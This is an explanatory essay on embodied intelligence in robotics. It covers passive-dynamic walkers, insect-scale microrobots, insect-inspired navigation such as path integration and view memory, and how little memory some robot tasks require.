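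A cruise control holds a steady speed by measuring the speed, comparing it with a target and adjusting the engine. The wheel's steady speed follows from the slope and the spokes, without a sensor or a target. But a wheel that starts too slowly rocks back instead of rolling on. On a 2.5 percent slope, it needs about 2.54G to get over the next spoke, so a start 6 percent below its steady speed is too slow.

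### From spokes to legs

McGeer then imagined keeping only two spokes, joining them with a hinge at the hub and leaving a piece of rim on each as a curved foot. One leg rolls forward over its foot while the other swings like a pendulum. If the swinging leg reaches the right angle just as the other finishes rolling, its foot takes over and the hub travels as smoothly as if the rim were whole. In the ideal case, with a large mass at the hip, a step takes about 0.65 of the leg's full pendulum period, whatever the step's length. The leg's build therefore sets the timing of the step, whereas in many walking robots a program sets it.

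McGeer's machine had legs about half a metre long, with a central leg between two outer ones so that it couldn't fall sideways. It was started by hand at the top of a ramp and settled into a steady gait after a few steps. On a 2.5 percent slope it walked at 0.46 metres a second. McGeer calculated that a small error in speed shrinks to 0.70 of its size with each step, close to the wheel's 0.74. A small mismatch between speed and step length shrinks to 0.83 of its size and changes sign, so a step that is too long is followed by one that is too short, until the wobble dies out.

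The test machine did have tiny motors, which lifted its feet because its stiff legs would otherwise have scraped the ground in mid-stride. Walking used about 0.2 joules a step, and the motors wasted about 3. Knees make these motors unnecessary, and McGeer's calculations showed that a knee can bend and straighten passively as the leg swings. Collins, Wisse and Ruina (2001) later built an unpowered walker with two legs, knees and swinging arms. It stood 85 centimetres tall, weighed 4.8 kilograms and walked at 0.51 metres a second down a 3.1-degree slope, which supplied 1.3 watts.

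### Adding a little power

In *Efficient bipedal robots based on passive-dynamic walkers*, Collins, Ruina and colleagues (2005) presented three robots that walked on level ground, using small power sources instead of a downhill slope. Teams at Cornell University, Delft University of Technology and MIT each built one.

The Cornell robot has no motor at the hip. While a leg swings forward, everything that could drive the robot is off. When switches under the swinging foot detect that it is about to land, the program releases a spring in the other ankle, which pushes the robot forward. A small motor slowly rewinds the spring, a latch frees the knee, and the legs swap roles. The program is 68 lines long and is a finite state machine, like the modules in Brooks's robot Allen. It receives about 20 bits of sensor information per step, and only seven of those are about the outside world. They record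 when the foot touches the ground. The program doesn't regulate the robot's speed, its path or the angles of its joints.

Delft's robot needs about 30 lines of code and one sensor reading per step, the time when the foot touches the ground. Air-powered muscles at the hip swing the leg forward fast enough to keep the robot from falling forward. The ankles steer like a skateboard. When the robot leans to one side, the foot turns that way, which helps keep the robot upright.

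The MIT team wanted to know whether a suitable body makes control easier to learn. Their robot had motors only in its ankles and could walk down a ramp with the ankles locked. On level ground, a learning program made small random changes to 35 numbers in the controller at every step and used the results to work out which changes improved the walk. It usually found a good controller in about 10 minutes, or 600 steps, without a simulation or any initial knowledge of how to walk. That controller was more stable than any the team had designed by hand, and it kept adapting as the robot moved between surfaces such as tiles and carpet. Earlier attempts by other groups had needed a prohibitive number of trials in simulation or a set of ready-made movements. The team had also left out knees to keep the learning problem small, so the passive gait was not the only thing that made learning easier.

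### Cost of transport

Engineers compare the energy use of machines of different sizes by their cost of transport, c = P/(Wv), which is power divided by weight times speed. It has no units, and a lower figure is better. The Cornell robot used 11 watts, weighed 12.7 kilograms (a force of about 125 newtons) and walked at 0.4 metres a second, so its cost of transport was 11/(125 × 0.4), or about 0.2, which is about the same as a walking human's. For a machine powered only by gravity, the cost of transport equals the slope, so for McGeer's walker it was 0.025, excluding the motors in its feet.

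The conventional robot in the comparison was Honda's humanoid Asimo, whose computer controlled every joint angle at all times. *Powered bipedal robots based on unpowered walking toys* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2004), an earlier draft of the 2005 paper, gives the figures behind the estimate of Asimo's energy use. Asimo weighed 52 kilograms, and its battery of 38.4 volts and 10 amp-hours reportedly lasted for half an hour of walking at 1.6 kilometres an hour. If that emptied the battery, Asimo used 768 watts. Its cost of transport, the energy used per unit of weight and distance, was then about 3.4, though both versions of the paper give 3.2.

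Collins and colleagues also estimated a mechanical cost, which counts only the work that motors or muscles do on the body.

| Walker | Total cost | Mechanical cost | Control while walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.2 | 0.05 | nervous system |
| Cornell | 0.2 | 0.055 | 68 lines of code |
| Delft | 5.3 | 0.08 | about 30 lines of code |
| MIT | 10.5 | at least 0.02 | learned controller with 35 parameters |
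| Asimo | 3.2 | 1.6 | continuous control of all joint angles |

Only the Cornell robot matched a human in total energy used per unit of weight and distance. The other two used more than Asimo, for reasons that have little to do with their gaits. Delft's robot lost most of its energy reducing the pressure of its gas supply, and MIT's was light and slow but carried a powerful computer. The mechanical column is better evidence that these gaits need little work, although Asimo's 1.6 is half its total, based on a guess about its gears' efficiency.

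Asimo could also do much more than the Cornell robot, which could only walk forward. Asimo could turn, step sideways, climb stairs and avoid obstacles. At the Cornell robot's best, about 30 percent of its launches succeeded, and uneven ground could make it fall. The comparison doesn't show how much of Asimo's extra power was needed for its additional abilities and how much was wasted. Collins and colleagues suspected that much of the extra power went to motors alternately doing work and absorbing it.

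### Robots the size of insects

Simplifying control matters for another reason in robots that weigh a few dozen milligrams, because they can hardly carry a battery and a processor. RoBeetle, a crawling robot from 2020, weighs 88 milligrams and has no electronics. *Embodied Intelligence for Advanced Bioinspired Microrobotics* (Pérez-Arancibia, 2025) explains how its muscle works. The muscle is a wire of nitinol, an alloy that contracts when it gets hot enough, with a rough coat of platinum. Methanol vapour burns on the platinum without a flame and heats the wire past about 90°C. As the wire contracts, it works a mechanism that cuts its supply of methanol. The wire then cools, a leaf spring stretches it again, and the fuel returns. The legs slide more easily forwards than backwards, so each cycle moves the robot slightly forward.

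The wire's temperature and length affect what happens next, so they are internal state. They aren't representations, because they don't stand for anything in RoBeetle's surroundings.

Truby and Li (2020), in *Integrating chemical fuels and artificial muscles for untethered microrobots*, point out that methanol stores roughly ten times as much energy per kilogram as the best miniature batteries. They also note that RoBeetle crawls only forwards, at 0.76 millimetres a second, and that nobody can steer it or change its speed.

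Some of its relatives are faster but depend on electronics. *A New 1-mg Fast Unimorph SMA-Based Actuator for Microrobotics* (Trygstad, Nguyen and Pérez-Arancibia, 2023) describes the 8-milligram MiniBug, which crawls at up to 6.5 millimetres a second, and the 56-milligram WaterStrider, which rows across water at about 6 millimetres a second and can turn by 8 degrees a second. In both, a circuit sets the rhythm by heating the wires with timed pulses of current, and the body turns each pulse into a step or a stroke. In a similar crawler, SMALLBug, changing the pulse rate is enough to change the gait, from a crawl at 2 pulses a second to a shuffle at 10 and a gallop at 20.

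Flying leaves more for the controller to do. The Bee++, a 95-milligram robot, has four wings, and the air tilts them to a useful angle as they flap. The robot still needs a sophisticated control program to adjust the flapping of each wing in flight.

### Limbs that fall into step

Comoretto, Schomaker and Overvelde (2024) made legs that need only a steady flow of air (*Physical synchronization of soft self-oscillating limbs for fast and autonomous locomotion*, published in *Science* in May 2025). Each leg is a soft silicone tube bent double, and it moves much like the fabric figures that wave outside car dealerships. A kink in the tube holds back the air, so the pressure behind it rises and pushes the kink along. A new kink then forms nearer the inlet, and the pressure drops until the new kink closes enough to hold back the air. The tip of the tube traces a loop about 100 times a second,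 pushing back along the ground and then swinging forward.

A robot with four smaller tubes ran at 1.1 metres, or 30 body lengths, a second. Short air channels between the tubes kept them synchronised. The robot drew about 85 watts through a hose, which gave it a cost of transport of about 1,926. No lightweight onboard source can currently supply that much air power.

To build a robot without an air hose, the team made limbs from plastic pouches that need much less air. The robot weighs 76.7 grams, carries a battery and hops at 18.1 centimetres a second. Each of its two limbs has its own pump, and no air passes between them. The limbs beat at their own rates when the robot is upside down, but they synchronise when it stands on a flat surface or on gravel, because the movement of one limb travels through the body and the ground and triggers the other.

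In water, the limbs switched within seconds to beating alternately. The robot swayed from side to side as it swam, and when the researchers held it to stop the swaying, the limbs lost their common rhythm. This is good evidence that the swaying coordinated the limbs. When the robot hit an obstacle, the contact put its limbs out of step and it turned on the spot. It got out of a U-shaped trap this way, after several random changes of direction.

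The robot could move without control signals, but its random turns couldn't take it to a chosen place. Comoretto and colleagues therefore added two light sensors, each of which switched on the limb on the opposite side. This crossed wiring, the same as in Braitenberg's vehicle, let the robot follow a person carrying a lamp.

The hopping robot's design reduces the need for control, but it doesn't save energy. The robot's cost of transport is about 11, similar to a mouse's. At its weight and speed, that is about 1.5 watts, of which the air driving its limbs accounts for only about 0.12 watts.

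### Does a body compute?

Pérez-Arancibia finds the principles of embodied intelligence in an ancient Greek water clock, whose float valve kept the water at a constant level, and in the governor that regulated James Watt's steam engines. That standard is so broad that it also covers a toilet cistern. The word "computation" can be applied too broadly as well. The equation s′ = f(s, a), which gives a system's next state from its current state and an action, also describes a falling brick. If every physical process counts as computing, we learn nothing about a leg by calling it a computer. A rimless wheel also can't be reprogrammed as a computer can, because its spokes and the slope determine the speed at which it settles.

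The objection is correct about the vocabulary, but it doesn't change the engineering results. Without either word, we can still ask how much control effort the body saves, meaning how much the controller would otherwise have to sense, calculate and command. The brick saves none, because it never needed a controller to fall. The Cornell robot's 20 bits a step are a reasonable measure of what its controller still has to do. AMOLF, the Dutch institute where Comoretto's team works, describes machines that "behave as if they had a computer, without actually needing one", which seems about right.

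Measuring the saving requires a second machine that does the same job with an ordinary controller. Asimo doesn't qualify because it did much more than the Cornell robot. A better comparison would be a copy of the Cornell robot with a motor at every joint and a program that makes it follow the same gait.

Some of the effort also moves from the controller to the designers. The Cornell team tried feet of various shapes and stiffnesses, and only one version walked. According to an announcement from the University of Southern California's engineering school, *Viterbi Researchers Create The Lightest, Smallest, Fully Autonomous Crawling Microrobot* (2020), the research behind RoBeetle had begun more than six years earlier.

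### What it costs in flexibility

A body that suits one gait is hard to use for another. A passive walker may need new legs to change its gait, whereas a programmer can change Asimo's in software. In McGeer's passive walker, even a little friction in the hip was enough to eliminate the walking cycle, and moving the legs' centre of mass by a few millimetres noticeably changed how the machine had to be started. His calculations suggested that a typical passive walker could survive a shove about a quarter as strong as the one needed to topple it when it stood still with its legs locked.

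Pérez-Arancibia advises designers of tiny robots to accept limited programmability in return for robustness, simplicity and low weight. Truby and Li are less satisfied with this trade-off, since omitting electronics also makes it harder to add advanced behaviours or communicate with the robot. For larger walkers, Bhounsule (2017) concluded in *Control based on passive dynamic walking* that powered passive-dynamic robots were efficient but had shown limited stability, robustness and versatility.

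Building several gaits into the same body can recover some flexibility. Springy robots usually settle into the single gait that matches their strongest natural oscillation. In *Exploring Nonlinear Body Oscillations for Natural Quadruped Gaits*, Schmidt, Calzolari and colleagues (2026) designed a four-legged robot, eBert, with soft springs at all twelve joints. They calculated that its body could oscillate in six distinct ways, including swaying sideways, rocking back and forth and bouncing up and down. A simple controller keeps an oscillation going by giving the motors a small jolt each time the body reverses direction. The real robot produced all six oscillations, and in some of them the body's passive response supplied up to 80 percent of the positive mechanical work in each cycle.

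To make eBert walk, the team added commands that moved its free feet forward and used an automatic search to choose the step length. In simulation, each oscillation produced a different gait with its own speed, and most of this carried over to the hardware. The controller can change the gait by exciting a different oscillation, without changing the legs. But eBert's springs have a fixed stiffness, whereas an animal can stiffen its legs by tensing its muscles. A gait very different from these six would probably need different springs, or motors strong enough to work against the existing springs.

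## Insect brains as patterns for robot control

A well-built body can keep a robot moving but can't direct it to a destination. Comoretto's hopping robot needed two light sensors to follow a lamp, and without a lamp it could only wander. Insects find their way back to places they can't see, and their brains are small enough for engineers to copy in part.

A honeybee's brain occupies just over one cubic millimetre and has fewer than 960,000 neurons, compared with roughly 86 billion in a human brain. According to *Are Transformers Truly Foundational for Robotics?* (Marshall and Barron, 2024), a bee can navigate over several kilometres, find scattered, short-lived flowers, choose among them according to the colony's needs, and tell its hive mates where they are. It can fly without practice, and it learns enough to navigate the area in about twenty minutes of flying around the hive. A University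 of Freiburg team that tracked bees by drone found that each bee repeats its own route to within centimetres, according to Open Magazine's *Honey Bees Follow Personal Flight Routes With Incredible Precision, Study Finds* (2026).

Nobody has counted the connections between a bee's neurons. Marshall and Barron estimate fewer than half a billion, by extrapolating from the fruit fly.

### A ring of heading cells

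To hold a course, an insect has to know which way it is facing. Sunlight scattered by the air becomes polarised, meaning its waves vibrate mostly in one direction. That direction varies across the sky in a pattern centred on the sun. Insects can see this pattern, so they can work out their heading from a patch of blue sky even when the sun is behind a tree. The pattern directly overhead looks the same after a half-turn, so the insect needs another cue to tell forwards from backwards.

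The central complex, a region in the middle of the insect brain, keeps track of the insect's heading. Models of it use a ring attractor, a circle of cells in which each cell stands for one direction. Suppose there are eight, for north, north-east and so on. Each cell excites its neighbours and inhibits the cells on the far side, so the activity gathers into a single patch. If the patch is at north and the insect turns 45 degrees to the right, signals from the turn push the patch to north-east. The sky compass also pulls the patch towards the heading it detects. When a bush hides the sky, the patch stays where it is, so the insect still has a heading. Logan Collins (2018), in *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"*, describes a simulation that Kakaria and de Bivort based on microscope images of a fly's brain. The simulation behaved as an attractor and reproduced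 the responses of the real circuit.

A ring attractor also smooths out bad readings, because one false signal is too weak to move the patch across the circle. Misiek, Philippides and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Control of Ant Learning Walks in a Mobile Robot*, measured this smoothing on a robot that estimated the direction of its starting point from camera images. Estimates a tenth of a second apart differed by 45 degrees on average before passing through a ring attractor, and by 14 degrees afterwards.

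### Path integration

An insect that knows its heading and how far it has moved can keep a running sum of its steps. Biologists call this path integration. If h is the heading, measured clockwise from north, and d is the length of a step, each step adds d × sin h to the distance east and d × cos h to the distance north.

For example, an ant leaves its nest at (0, 0) and walks 15 metres east, 12 metres north and 6 metres west. Adding up these moves puts it at (15, 0), then (15, 12), then (9, 12). To get home, the ant has to move by (−9, −12), which is √(9² + 12²) = 15 metres at 37 degrees west of south. It has walked 33 metres and can return in a straight line over ground it has never crossed.

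Errors in the sum are permanent. If the compass is wrong by 5 degrees during the second leg only, the ant records (10.05, 11.95) instead of (9, 12) and ends up about a metre from the nest. A constant 5-degree error for the whole trip does no harm, because the error on the way back cancels the error on the way out. The harmful errors are those that change during the trip, and longer trips have more of them.

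A brain can do this without storing x and y coordinates. In one model, each of eight cells in a ring adds up how far the insect has moved in that cell's direction. After the ant's trip, the north cell holds 12, the east cell 9 and the north-east cell (9 + 12)/√2, or 14.8. The opposite cells hold the same amounts below their resting level. Around the ring, these values form a wave whose height is the distance from home and whose lowest point gives the way back. Misiek and colleagues' robot stores its home vector in eight such units. Its units have no upper limit, but neurons have a maximum firing rate, which Misiek and colleagues suggest could make insects less precise far from home.

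### A memory for familiar views

Because path integration drifts, insects also remember what places look like. *A Model of Ant Route Navigation Driven by Scene Familiarity* (Baddeley, Graham and colleagues, 2012) shows that an ant could follow a route by judging only how familiar each view is. An ant usually looks where it is going, so if the view ahead is familiar, the ant has probably walked this way before. It can turn on the spot until the view looks most familiar and then walk forward, without recognising any object or knowing where it is on the route.

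The mushroom body, a part of the insect brain, could supply the familiarity signal. In *Using an Insect Mushroom Body Circuit to Encode Route Memory*, Ardin, Peng and colleagues (2016) enlarged a model of how flies learn smells. With almost no other changes, the model learned more than 80 views along an ant's route and reliably told them apart from very similar views off the route.

In *Visual Homing in Outdoor Robots Using Mushroom Body Circuits and Learning Walks*, Gattaux, Serres and colleagues (2025) put such a circuit on Antcar, a 25-centimetre-long car with a panoramic camera. The program shrinks each image to 32 by 32 pixels and picks out the edges. It then feeds the result through fixed, partly random connections to 5,000 simulated neurons, named Kenyon cells after their counterparts in the insect. Only the 50 most active cells stay on, so each view has its own set of 50. Every Kenyon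 cell also connects to an output neuron, with a connection strength that starts at 1. To learn a view, the program reduces the strength of the connections from that view's 50 cells towards 0.

To judge a new view, the program averages the strengths for the 50 cells that are now active. Suppose it has learned one view completely. A new view that shares 40 of the 50 cells scores 10/50 = 0.2, which means the view is familiar. An unrelated view would share about one cell in a hundred by chance and score 0.99.

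A memory like this can fill up. If every view activated a random set of cells, 400 views would use up 98 percent of the connections, and nearly everything would look familiar. Antcar learned 399 views for one side of its memory and still found its way, presumably because views from neighbouring spots activate many of the same cells.

Antcar can steer home without scanning. While a person drove it around the chosen home position, it sorted the views by whether home was on the left or the right. When someone then put it down elsewhere, it steered left if the view looked more like the first group and right if it looked more like the second. After learning from 282 metres of random driving, it returned from seven places up to 18 metres away and then circled at an average of 3.4 metres from home. In a further experiment, the researchers added an output neuron for views from home itself, which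 slowed the car as the views became more familiar. In three trials, the car stopped 0, 2 and 104 centimetres from home.

The memory took up less than 9 kilobytes. But during learning, the car used satellite positioning to determine which side home was on, so the experiment tested only the view memory, not the whole insect method.

### Optic flow

Insects can avoid walls and land without measuring distance. When an animal or robot moves, the scene appears to slide past it, an effect called optic flow. Nearby things appear to slide faster. For a camera pointing straight down, *TinySense* (Yu, Tran and colleagues, 2025) gives the flow as Ω = ω − v/z, where ω is the robot's own rotation, v its forward speed and z its height. In straight flight ω is zero, so the size of the flow is speed divided by height.

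A bee can slow down at the right rate for landing, without knowing its speed or height, by keeping the optic flow constant as it descends. If it holds the flow at 0.5 radians a second, it flies at 2 metres a second at a height of 4 metres, half a metre a second at 1 metre, and 5 centimetres a second at 10 centimetres.

A bee can also use flow to steer between walls. In a corridor 3 metres wide, a bee flying at 1 metre a second, 1 metre from the left wall, sees a flow of 1 radian a second on the left and 0.5 on the right. If it moves away from the side with the faster flow until the two are equal, it ends up in the middle. Both rules suit a reactive controller because they use only what the eyes see at that moment.

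A blank wall produces no visible optic flow, and there is hardly any flow straight ahead, where a collision is most likely. Flow alone can't separate speed from distance, so a robot that uses it for path integration must also measure its height, usually with a small laser. Yu and colleagues replaced the laser with an air-pressure sensor, which brought a complete set of sensors for hovering down to 78 milligrams, light enough for an insect-sized robot. They tested it on a palm-sized drone and processed the readings afterwards on a computer. At that time, no aircraft under a gram had sustained a hover without guidance from sensors in the room. In November 2026, Zewe reported in *This featherweight, flying robot carries its own sensors and computers* that an MIT team had built a very light flapping robot that could fly fast and precisely without the laboratory's motion-capture system.

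### Robots that find their way home

*AntBot: a Fully Insect-Inspired Hexapod Homing like Desert Ants* (Dupeyroux, Serres and Viollet, 2019) describes AntBot, a six-legged walking robot that homes by path integration alone. It has only 14 pixels. Two, behind rotating polarising filters, face the sky and act as a compass. The other twelve measure optic flow, and the robot also counts its strides. The team compared five versions of path integration in 130 homing experiments. With all the ant-like senses in use, the average error was 0.67 percent of the distance travelled, or about 7 centimetres in 10 metres. New Electronics' *The first walking robot that moves without GPS* gives a precision of up to 1 centimetre after 14 metres, which must be a best case.

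AntBot's trips were short enough that drift mattered little. *Visual route following for tiny autonomous robots* (van Dijk, De Wagter and de Croon, 2024) describes a 56-gram drone with 192 kilobytes of working memory that makes longer trips by combining path integration with stored views. On the way out, the drone takes a panoramic snapshot every metre or two. It averages each image from top to bottom into a single row and keeps only the broadest light and dark bands, which fit into 16 bytes. On the way back, it uses path integration to get near the place where it took the last snapshot, then moves to reduce the difference between that snapshot and its current view. When the two match, it has cancelled its drift and sets off for the next snapshot location.

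For a route of 56 metres, the drone stored 31 snapshots and the movements between them in 0.65 kilobytes. When it relied on views without path integration, the snapshots had to be 25 centimetres apart, and the battery ran out before it got back. The drone also flew 100 metres by going back and forth along a 5-metre line, with a snapshot at one end to correct its position. The 56-metre route also repeated a single U shape in a small arena. These flights show that drift doesn't build up, but they don't show that the drone can cross 100 metres of new ground. The drone also has to retrace its route exactly, and the method assumes that nothing has moved into the way.

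The newest drone from the same laboratory at Delft flies straight home, as a bee does, instead of retracing a winding route. *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights* (Ou, Hagenaars and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, called Bee-Nav. The drone first makes a short flight near home, taking panoramic images and recording with each one where home is according to path integration. A small neural network learns from these records to estimate the direction and distance home from an image. The drone can then fly far away, come straight back by path integration, and use the network to guide it over the last few metres.

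The path integration that provides the training examples is inaccurate, but homing tolerates large errors. If a drone is 10 metres from home and flies one metre in a direction that is 40 degrees off course, it still ends up 74 centimetres closer. Small steps keep reducing the distance as long as the error stays below 90 degrees. In simulated forests, the network did better than a program that stored every training image and looked up the best matches.

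In a 10-metre indoor arena, all 48 homing flights ended within half a metre of home. The full method also worked every time on flights of 30 to 110 metres, mostly with a network of 3.4 kilobytes. At a large, open test site, that network wasn't accurate enough, so the team used one of 42.3 kilobytes and put objects on the ground as landmarks. Success there fell to 80 percent in light wind and 50 percent in strong wind, based on only four or five flights in each setting, partly because the wind tilted the camera. In most experiments, a laptop trained the network after the learning flight, though the drone could also train it on board.

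| Robot | How it gets home | Memory for views | Trip | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntBot, Dupeyroux and colleagues | sky compass, strides, optic flow | none | about 14 m | average error 0.67% of distance |
| 56-gram drone, van Dijk and colleagues | path integration and snapshots | 0.65 kB, including movements | 56 m out | retraced its route |
| Antcar, Gattaux and colleagues | familiar views | under 9 kB | up to 18 m from home | circled 3.4 m from home on average |
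| Bee-Nav, Ou and colleagues | path integration, then views | 3.4 kB | 30–110 m | within 0.5 m in all flights |
| Bee-Nav, large outdoor site | path integration, then views | 42.3 kB | 200–600 m | within 0.5 m in 70% of flights |

Somebody had to decide when each of these robots should learn and when it should set out, but the four-wheeled, 15-kilogram robot of Misiek and colleagues decides for itself. It compares the direction home from path integration with the direction from its view memory. When they disagree, it moves slowly in spirals, stops often to spin round and take pictures, and soon goes back. As the memory improves, the disagreement shrinks and the trips get longer and straighter. Real ants behave much like this before they start to forage.

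Over 44 walks on a lawn at the University of Sussex, the average disagreement fell from 87 degrees on the first walk to 36 degrees from the fifth onwards. The greatest distance from the start rose from 4 metres to 15. After each walk, the researchers put the robot down 12 metres from home and let it search by sight alone. The centre of its search was 13.9 metres from home in the first test and 1.8 metres in the later ones. When they moved three white cylinders near home by 4 metres, the search moved in the same direction, which is a good sign that the robot had learned the scene around it.

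Using path integration, the robot missed home by an average of 2.1 metres after walks of about 52 metres. Misiek and colleagues compare this with desert ants, whose median error was 5.9 metres after a 50-metre path. The comparison favours the robot, because 50 metres is about 100 times the robot's width but about 5,000 times an ant's length.

For the task of returning to a known place, these machines pass the test for claim A, that most robot tasks need much less than human cognition. Several of them found their way back with a few kilobytes of memory and no language, reasoning or general knowledge. They still needed suitable surroundings, and at the large outdoor site the researchers altered the surroundings to make them more suitable.

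### Marshall and Barron's case against transformers

Marshall and Barron use insects to argue against building robots on transformers, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. A transformer starts with almost no structure suited to a particular job, so it must learn nearly everything from data. Text is plentiful on the internet, but examples of robots moving have to come from real robots or simulators, and both are expensive. Marshall and Barron also note that even the reduced versions of one language model, Llama 3.1, need roughly 20 to 100 gigabytes of memory to run, so a robot would need a powerful processor on board or a wireless link to one elsewhere. Language models also make things up, and a robot that acts on that kind of error can hurt someone.

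Marshall and Barron argue that a bee's brain avoids these costs because it has structure. Separate regions handle smell, sight, the pattern of the sky and the choice of direction, and each exploits regularities in its own kind of information. A ring of cells, for example, suits headings because headings are circular. Engineers can study the brains that evolution has already produced, so they don't need to repeat hundreds of millions of years of it to use such designs. Marshall and Barron would still allow transformers as one component of a robot, perhaps for language, on top of these older mechanisms.

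Marshall has a financial interest in the conclusion because he is a founder and shareholder of Opteran Technologies, which sells insect-inspired autonomy. Barron is an unpaid adviser to the company. Both disclose these ties in the paper.

The argument that simpler control saves memory is sound for machines that only have to navigate. Bee-Nav's larger network takes up about 40 kilobytes, or two millionths of 20 gigabytes. Detailed maps are a fairer comparison because they do a similar job, and Ou and colleagues estimate that such maps need about a thousand times as much memory as their networks.

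The comparison of learning times is weaker. A bee learns its surroundings in twenty minutes because it hatches with a brain that evolution has already adapted to the task. Marshall and Barron acknowledge this and call evolution a massive form of "pretraining". It would be fairer to compare the bee's twenty minutes with the time a trained transformer takes to adapt to a new building than with the time needed to train one from scratch. Their claim that transformers do not reason at all is out of date for the models of 2026, but the argument about cost doesn't depend on it.

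Bee-Nav, which appeared two years after their paper, supports their case for small, specialised systems by doing a job that usually takes far more computing. It gives weaker support to their case for copying insect brains, because only its overall plan comes from the bee. The network that recognises views is a standard machine-learning type, trained in the usual way, and Ou and colleagues report that a mushroom-body design like Antcar's doesn't yet perform as well. The reduction in computing therefore seems to come more from choosing a narrow task and dividing it up as an insect does than from copying the neurons.

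None of these experiments compares an insect-inspired robot with a transformer on the same job. They also all involve travelling, mostly back home, and Bee-Nav can't do a job like clearing a table. Large models appeal to roboticists mainly because they might handle many different jobs and take spoken instructions, and homing experiments provide little evidence about either ability.

### What an insect stores

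Brooks used insects as evidence that capable behaviour doesn't need a central model of the world. The circuits above fit poorly with the stronger view that it needs no representation at all. The patch of activity in the ring stands for the insect's heading, and the running sum stands for the way home. Because the insect steers by both, they are representations in the strict sense. They let an ant walk straight back to its nest even when it can't see or smell the nest and so has no cue from it to react to.

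Ants that walk backwards provide even clearer evidence. A view memory works only when the ant faces the way it did when it learned the view, so an ant walking backwards shouldn't be able to use it. *How Ants Use Vision When Homing Backward* (Schwarz, Mangan and colleagues, 2017) reports that these ants turn to face forwards, recognise the scene and correct their course. They can then keep to the new course whichever way their bodies point. To do this, the ant must convert "straight ahead" into something like a compass direction and remember it after the familiar view has gone, which a purely reactive controller couldn't do.

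Marshall and Barron go further and credit insects with "a form of elementary world model", a single picture of the space around them in which objects have positions and values. If a world model has to predict the result of each possible action, a heading and a home vector don't amount to one. The ability to take shortcuts might come closer. If an ant remembers one feeding place at (9, 12) and another at (−5, 12), subtracting the first from the second gives (−14, 0), so it could walk 14 metres west from the first to the second without having made that trip before. Collins describes models of the central complex that can take such shortcuts. Biologists still disagree about whether insects have maps of this kind. Ou and colleagues say Bee-Nav has none, because it learns only one place. They think the subtraction would be easy to add as ordinary code but harder to carry out with neurons alone.

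## How much memory a task requires

An ant stores a heading and a home vector because it has to return to a nest it can't see. Other tasks require less memory, and we can calculate the exact amount for a few of them.

### One bit in a corridor

Suppose a robot drives into a T-shaped corridor to find its charger. A lamp at the entrance is equally likely to be on the left or right wall, and the charger is at the end of the arm on the same side. The robot drives down the middle of the corridor. When it reaches the junction, it can no longer see the lamp, and its sensor readings are the same whichever side the lamp was on.

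A controller with no memory has the form a = π(o), so identical readings lead to identical behaviour. It finds the charger half the time, whether it always turns left, always turns right, or picks a side at random.

With one bit of internal state, the robot succeeds every time. It sets the bit to 0 if the lamp is on the left and to 1 if the lamp is on the right, and at the junction it turns left for 0 and right for 1. The bit is a representation, because it stands for the charger's side and the robot uses it to steer. But the robot doesn't store a map, the length of the corridor or how far it has travelled.

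A robot would need two bits of memory to remember which of four exits to take at a junction. If ten lamps at the entrance showed which way to turn at ten successive two-way junctions, it would need ten bits. If each lamp were at its own junction instead, the robot could drive the same route with no memory, because memory only has to hold what the sensors can't detect when the robot acts.

A builder can even get rid of the single bit. A robot with a ring of distance sensors can steer towards the lamp when it sees one and otherwise keep the nearest wall at a fixed distance. It then drives along the wall that had the lamp and follows that wall round the corner to the charger. This controller is purely reactive, because the robot's position in the corridor stores the bit. The drawback is that nudging the robot across to the other wall changes the bit, whereas a bit in a memory chip would survive.

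### Finding a goal by touch

In *Path-Planning Strategies for a Point Mobile Automaton Moving Amidst Unknown Obstacles*, Lumelsky and Stepanov (1987) proved that an idealised robot doesn't need a map to cross an unfamiliar building. Their robot is a point on a flat surface. It knows its own coordinates and the target's, detects an obstacle only by touching it, and has a memory of "a few computer words". It can move straight towards the target, follow the edge of an obstacle, or stop. The obstacles can have almost any shape, as long as their edges have finite length.

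Some arrangements of obstacles make a robot circle forever if it simply heads for its target, goes around whatever is in the way, and heads for the target again as soon as the way ahead is clear. Lumelsky and Stepanov's two algorithms, which roboticists call Bug1 and Bug2, avoid this by storing a few numbers.

LaValle (2020) describes the Bug1 algorithm in a textbook. The robot drives straight at the target until it hits an obstacle, then turns left and follows the edge all the way round, recording the point closest to the target. After a full circuit, it returns to that point and sets off for the target again. If the obstacle still blocks the way from there, the target is unreachable and the robot can stop.

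Circling an obstacle adds one perimeter to the trip, and returning to the point closest to the target adds at most half a perimeter if the robot remembers which direction is shorter. The total path is therefore at most D + 1.5(p₁ + p₂ + …), where D is the straight-line distance to the target and p₁, p₂ and so on are the perimeters of the obstacles the robot meets.

Bug2 moves the robot along the straight line from the start to the target. When the robot hits an obstacle, it follows the edge until it meets that line again at a point closer to the target, then continues along the line. Its path is at most D + (n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + …)/2, where D is the distance from the start to the target, pᵢ is the perimeter of obstacle i, and nᵢ is the number of times the line crosses that obstacle's edge.

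For example, suppose the target is 20 metres away and there is one convex obstacle (one without dents) with a perimeter of 12 metres. Bug1 travels at most 20 + 1.5 × 12 = 38 metres. A straight line crosses the edge of a convex obstacle twice, so Bug2 travels at most 20 + (2 × 12)/2 = 32 metres. If the obstacle is a round tank centred halfway along the straight line to the target, Bug1 actually travels 34.2 metres and Bug2 travels 22.2. A robot with a map could reach the target in 20.4 metres.

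Bug2 does worse around obstacles with many dents. If a comb-shaped obstacle has a perimeter of 60 metres and the line crosses it ten times, the limit is 320 metres for Bug2 and 110 for Bug1.

Lumelsky and Stepanov also proved that no algorithm with the same senses can guarantee a much shorter path. For any such algorithm, there is a scene in which the robot travels at least D plus the perimeters of the nearby obstacles, less an arbitrarily small amount. In the proof, the robot starts at the closed end of an imaginary corridor. Once the algorithm finishes, only the stretches of wall that the robot touched become real obstacles. The robot would take the same path in this new scene, because it detects walls only by touching them. For convex obstacles, Bug2's guarantee matches this limit.

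A robot without a map can still travel much farther than it needs to. *Multidimensional online robot motion* notes that Bug1's path can be arbitrarily long compared with the best one. Suppose a thin wall one kilometre long crosses the 20-metre route halfway along, one metre from the wall's end. The best path is 20.1 metres, but Bug1 goes round the whole wall and travels about two kilometres.

The memory saving is just as large. In an area one kilometre square, a coordinate accurate to a centimetre takes 17 bits, so the robot can store the point where it hit an obstacle and the point closest to the target in 68 bits. It also has to track how far it has gone along the edge, but it can discard all these numbers when it leaves the obstacle. A map with one bit for every square centimetre would take 1.25 gigabytes.

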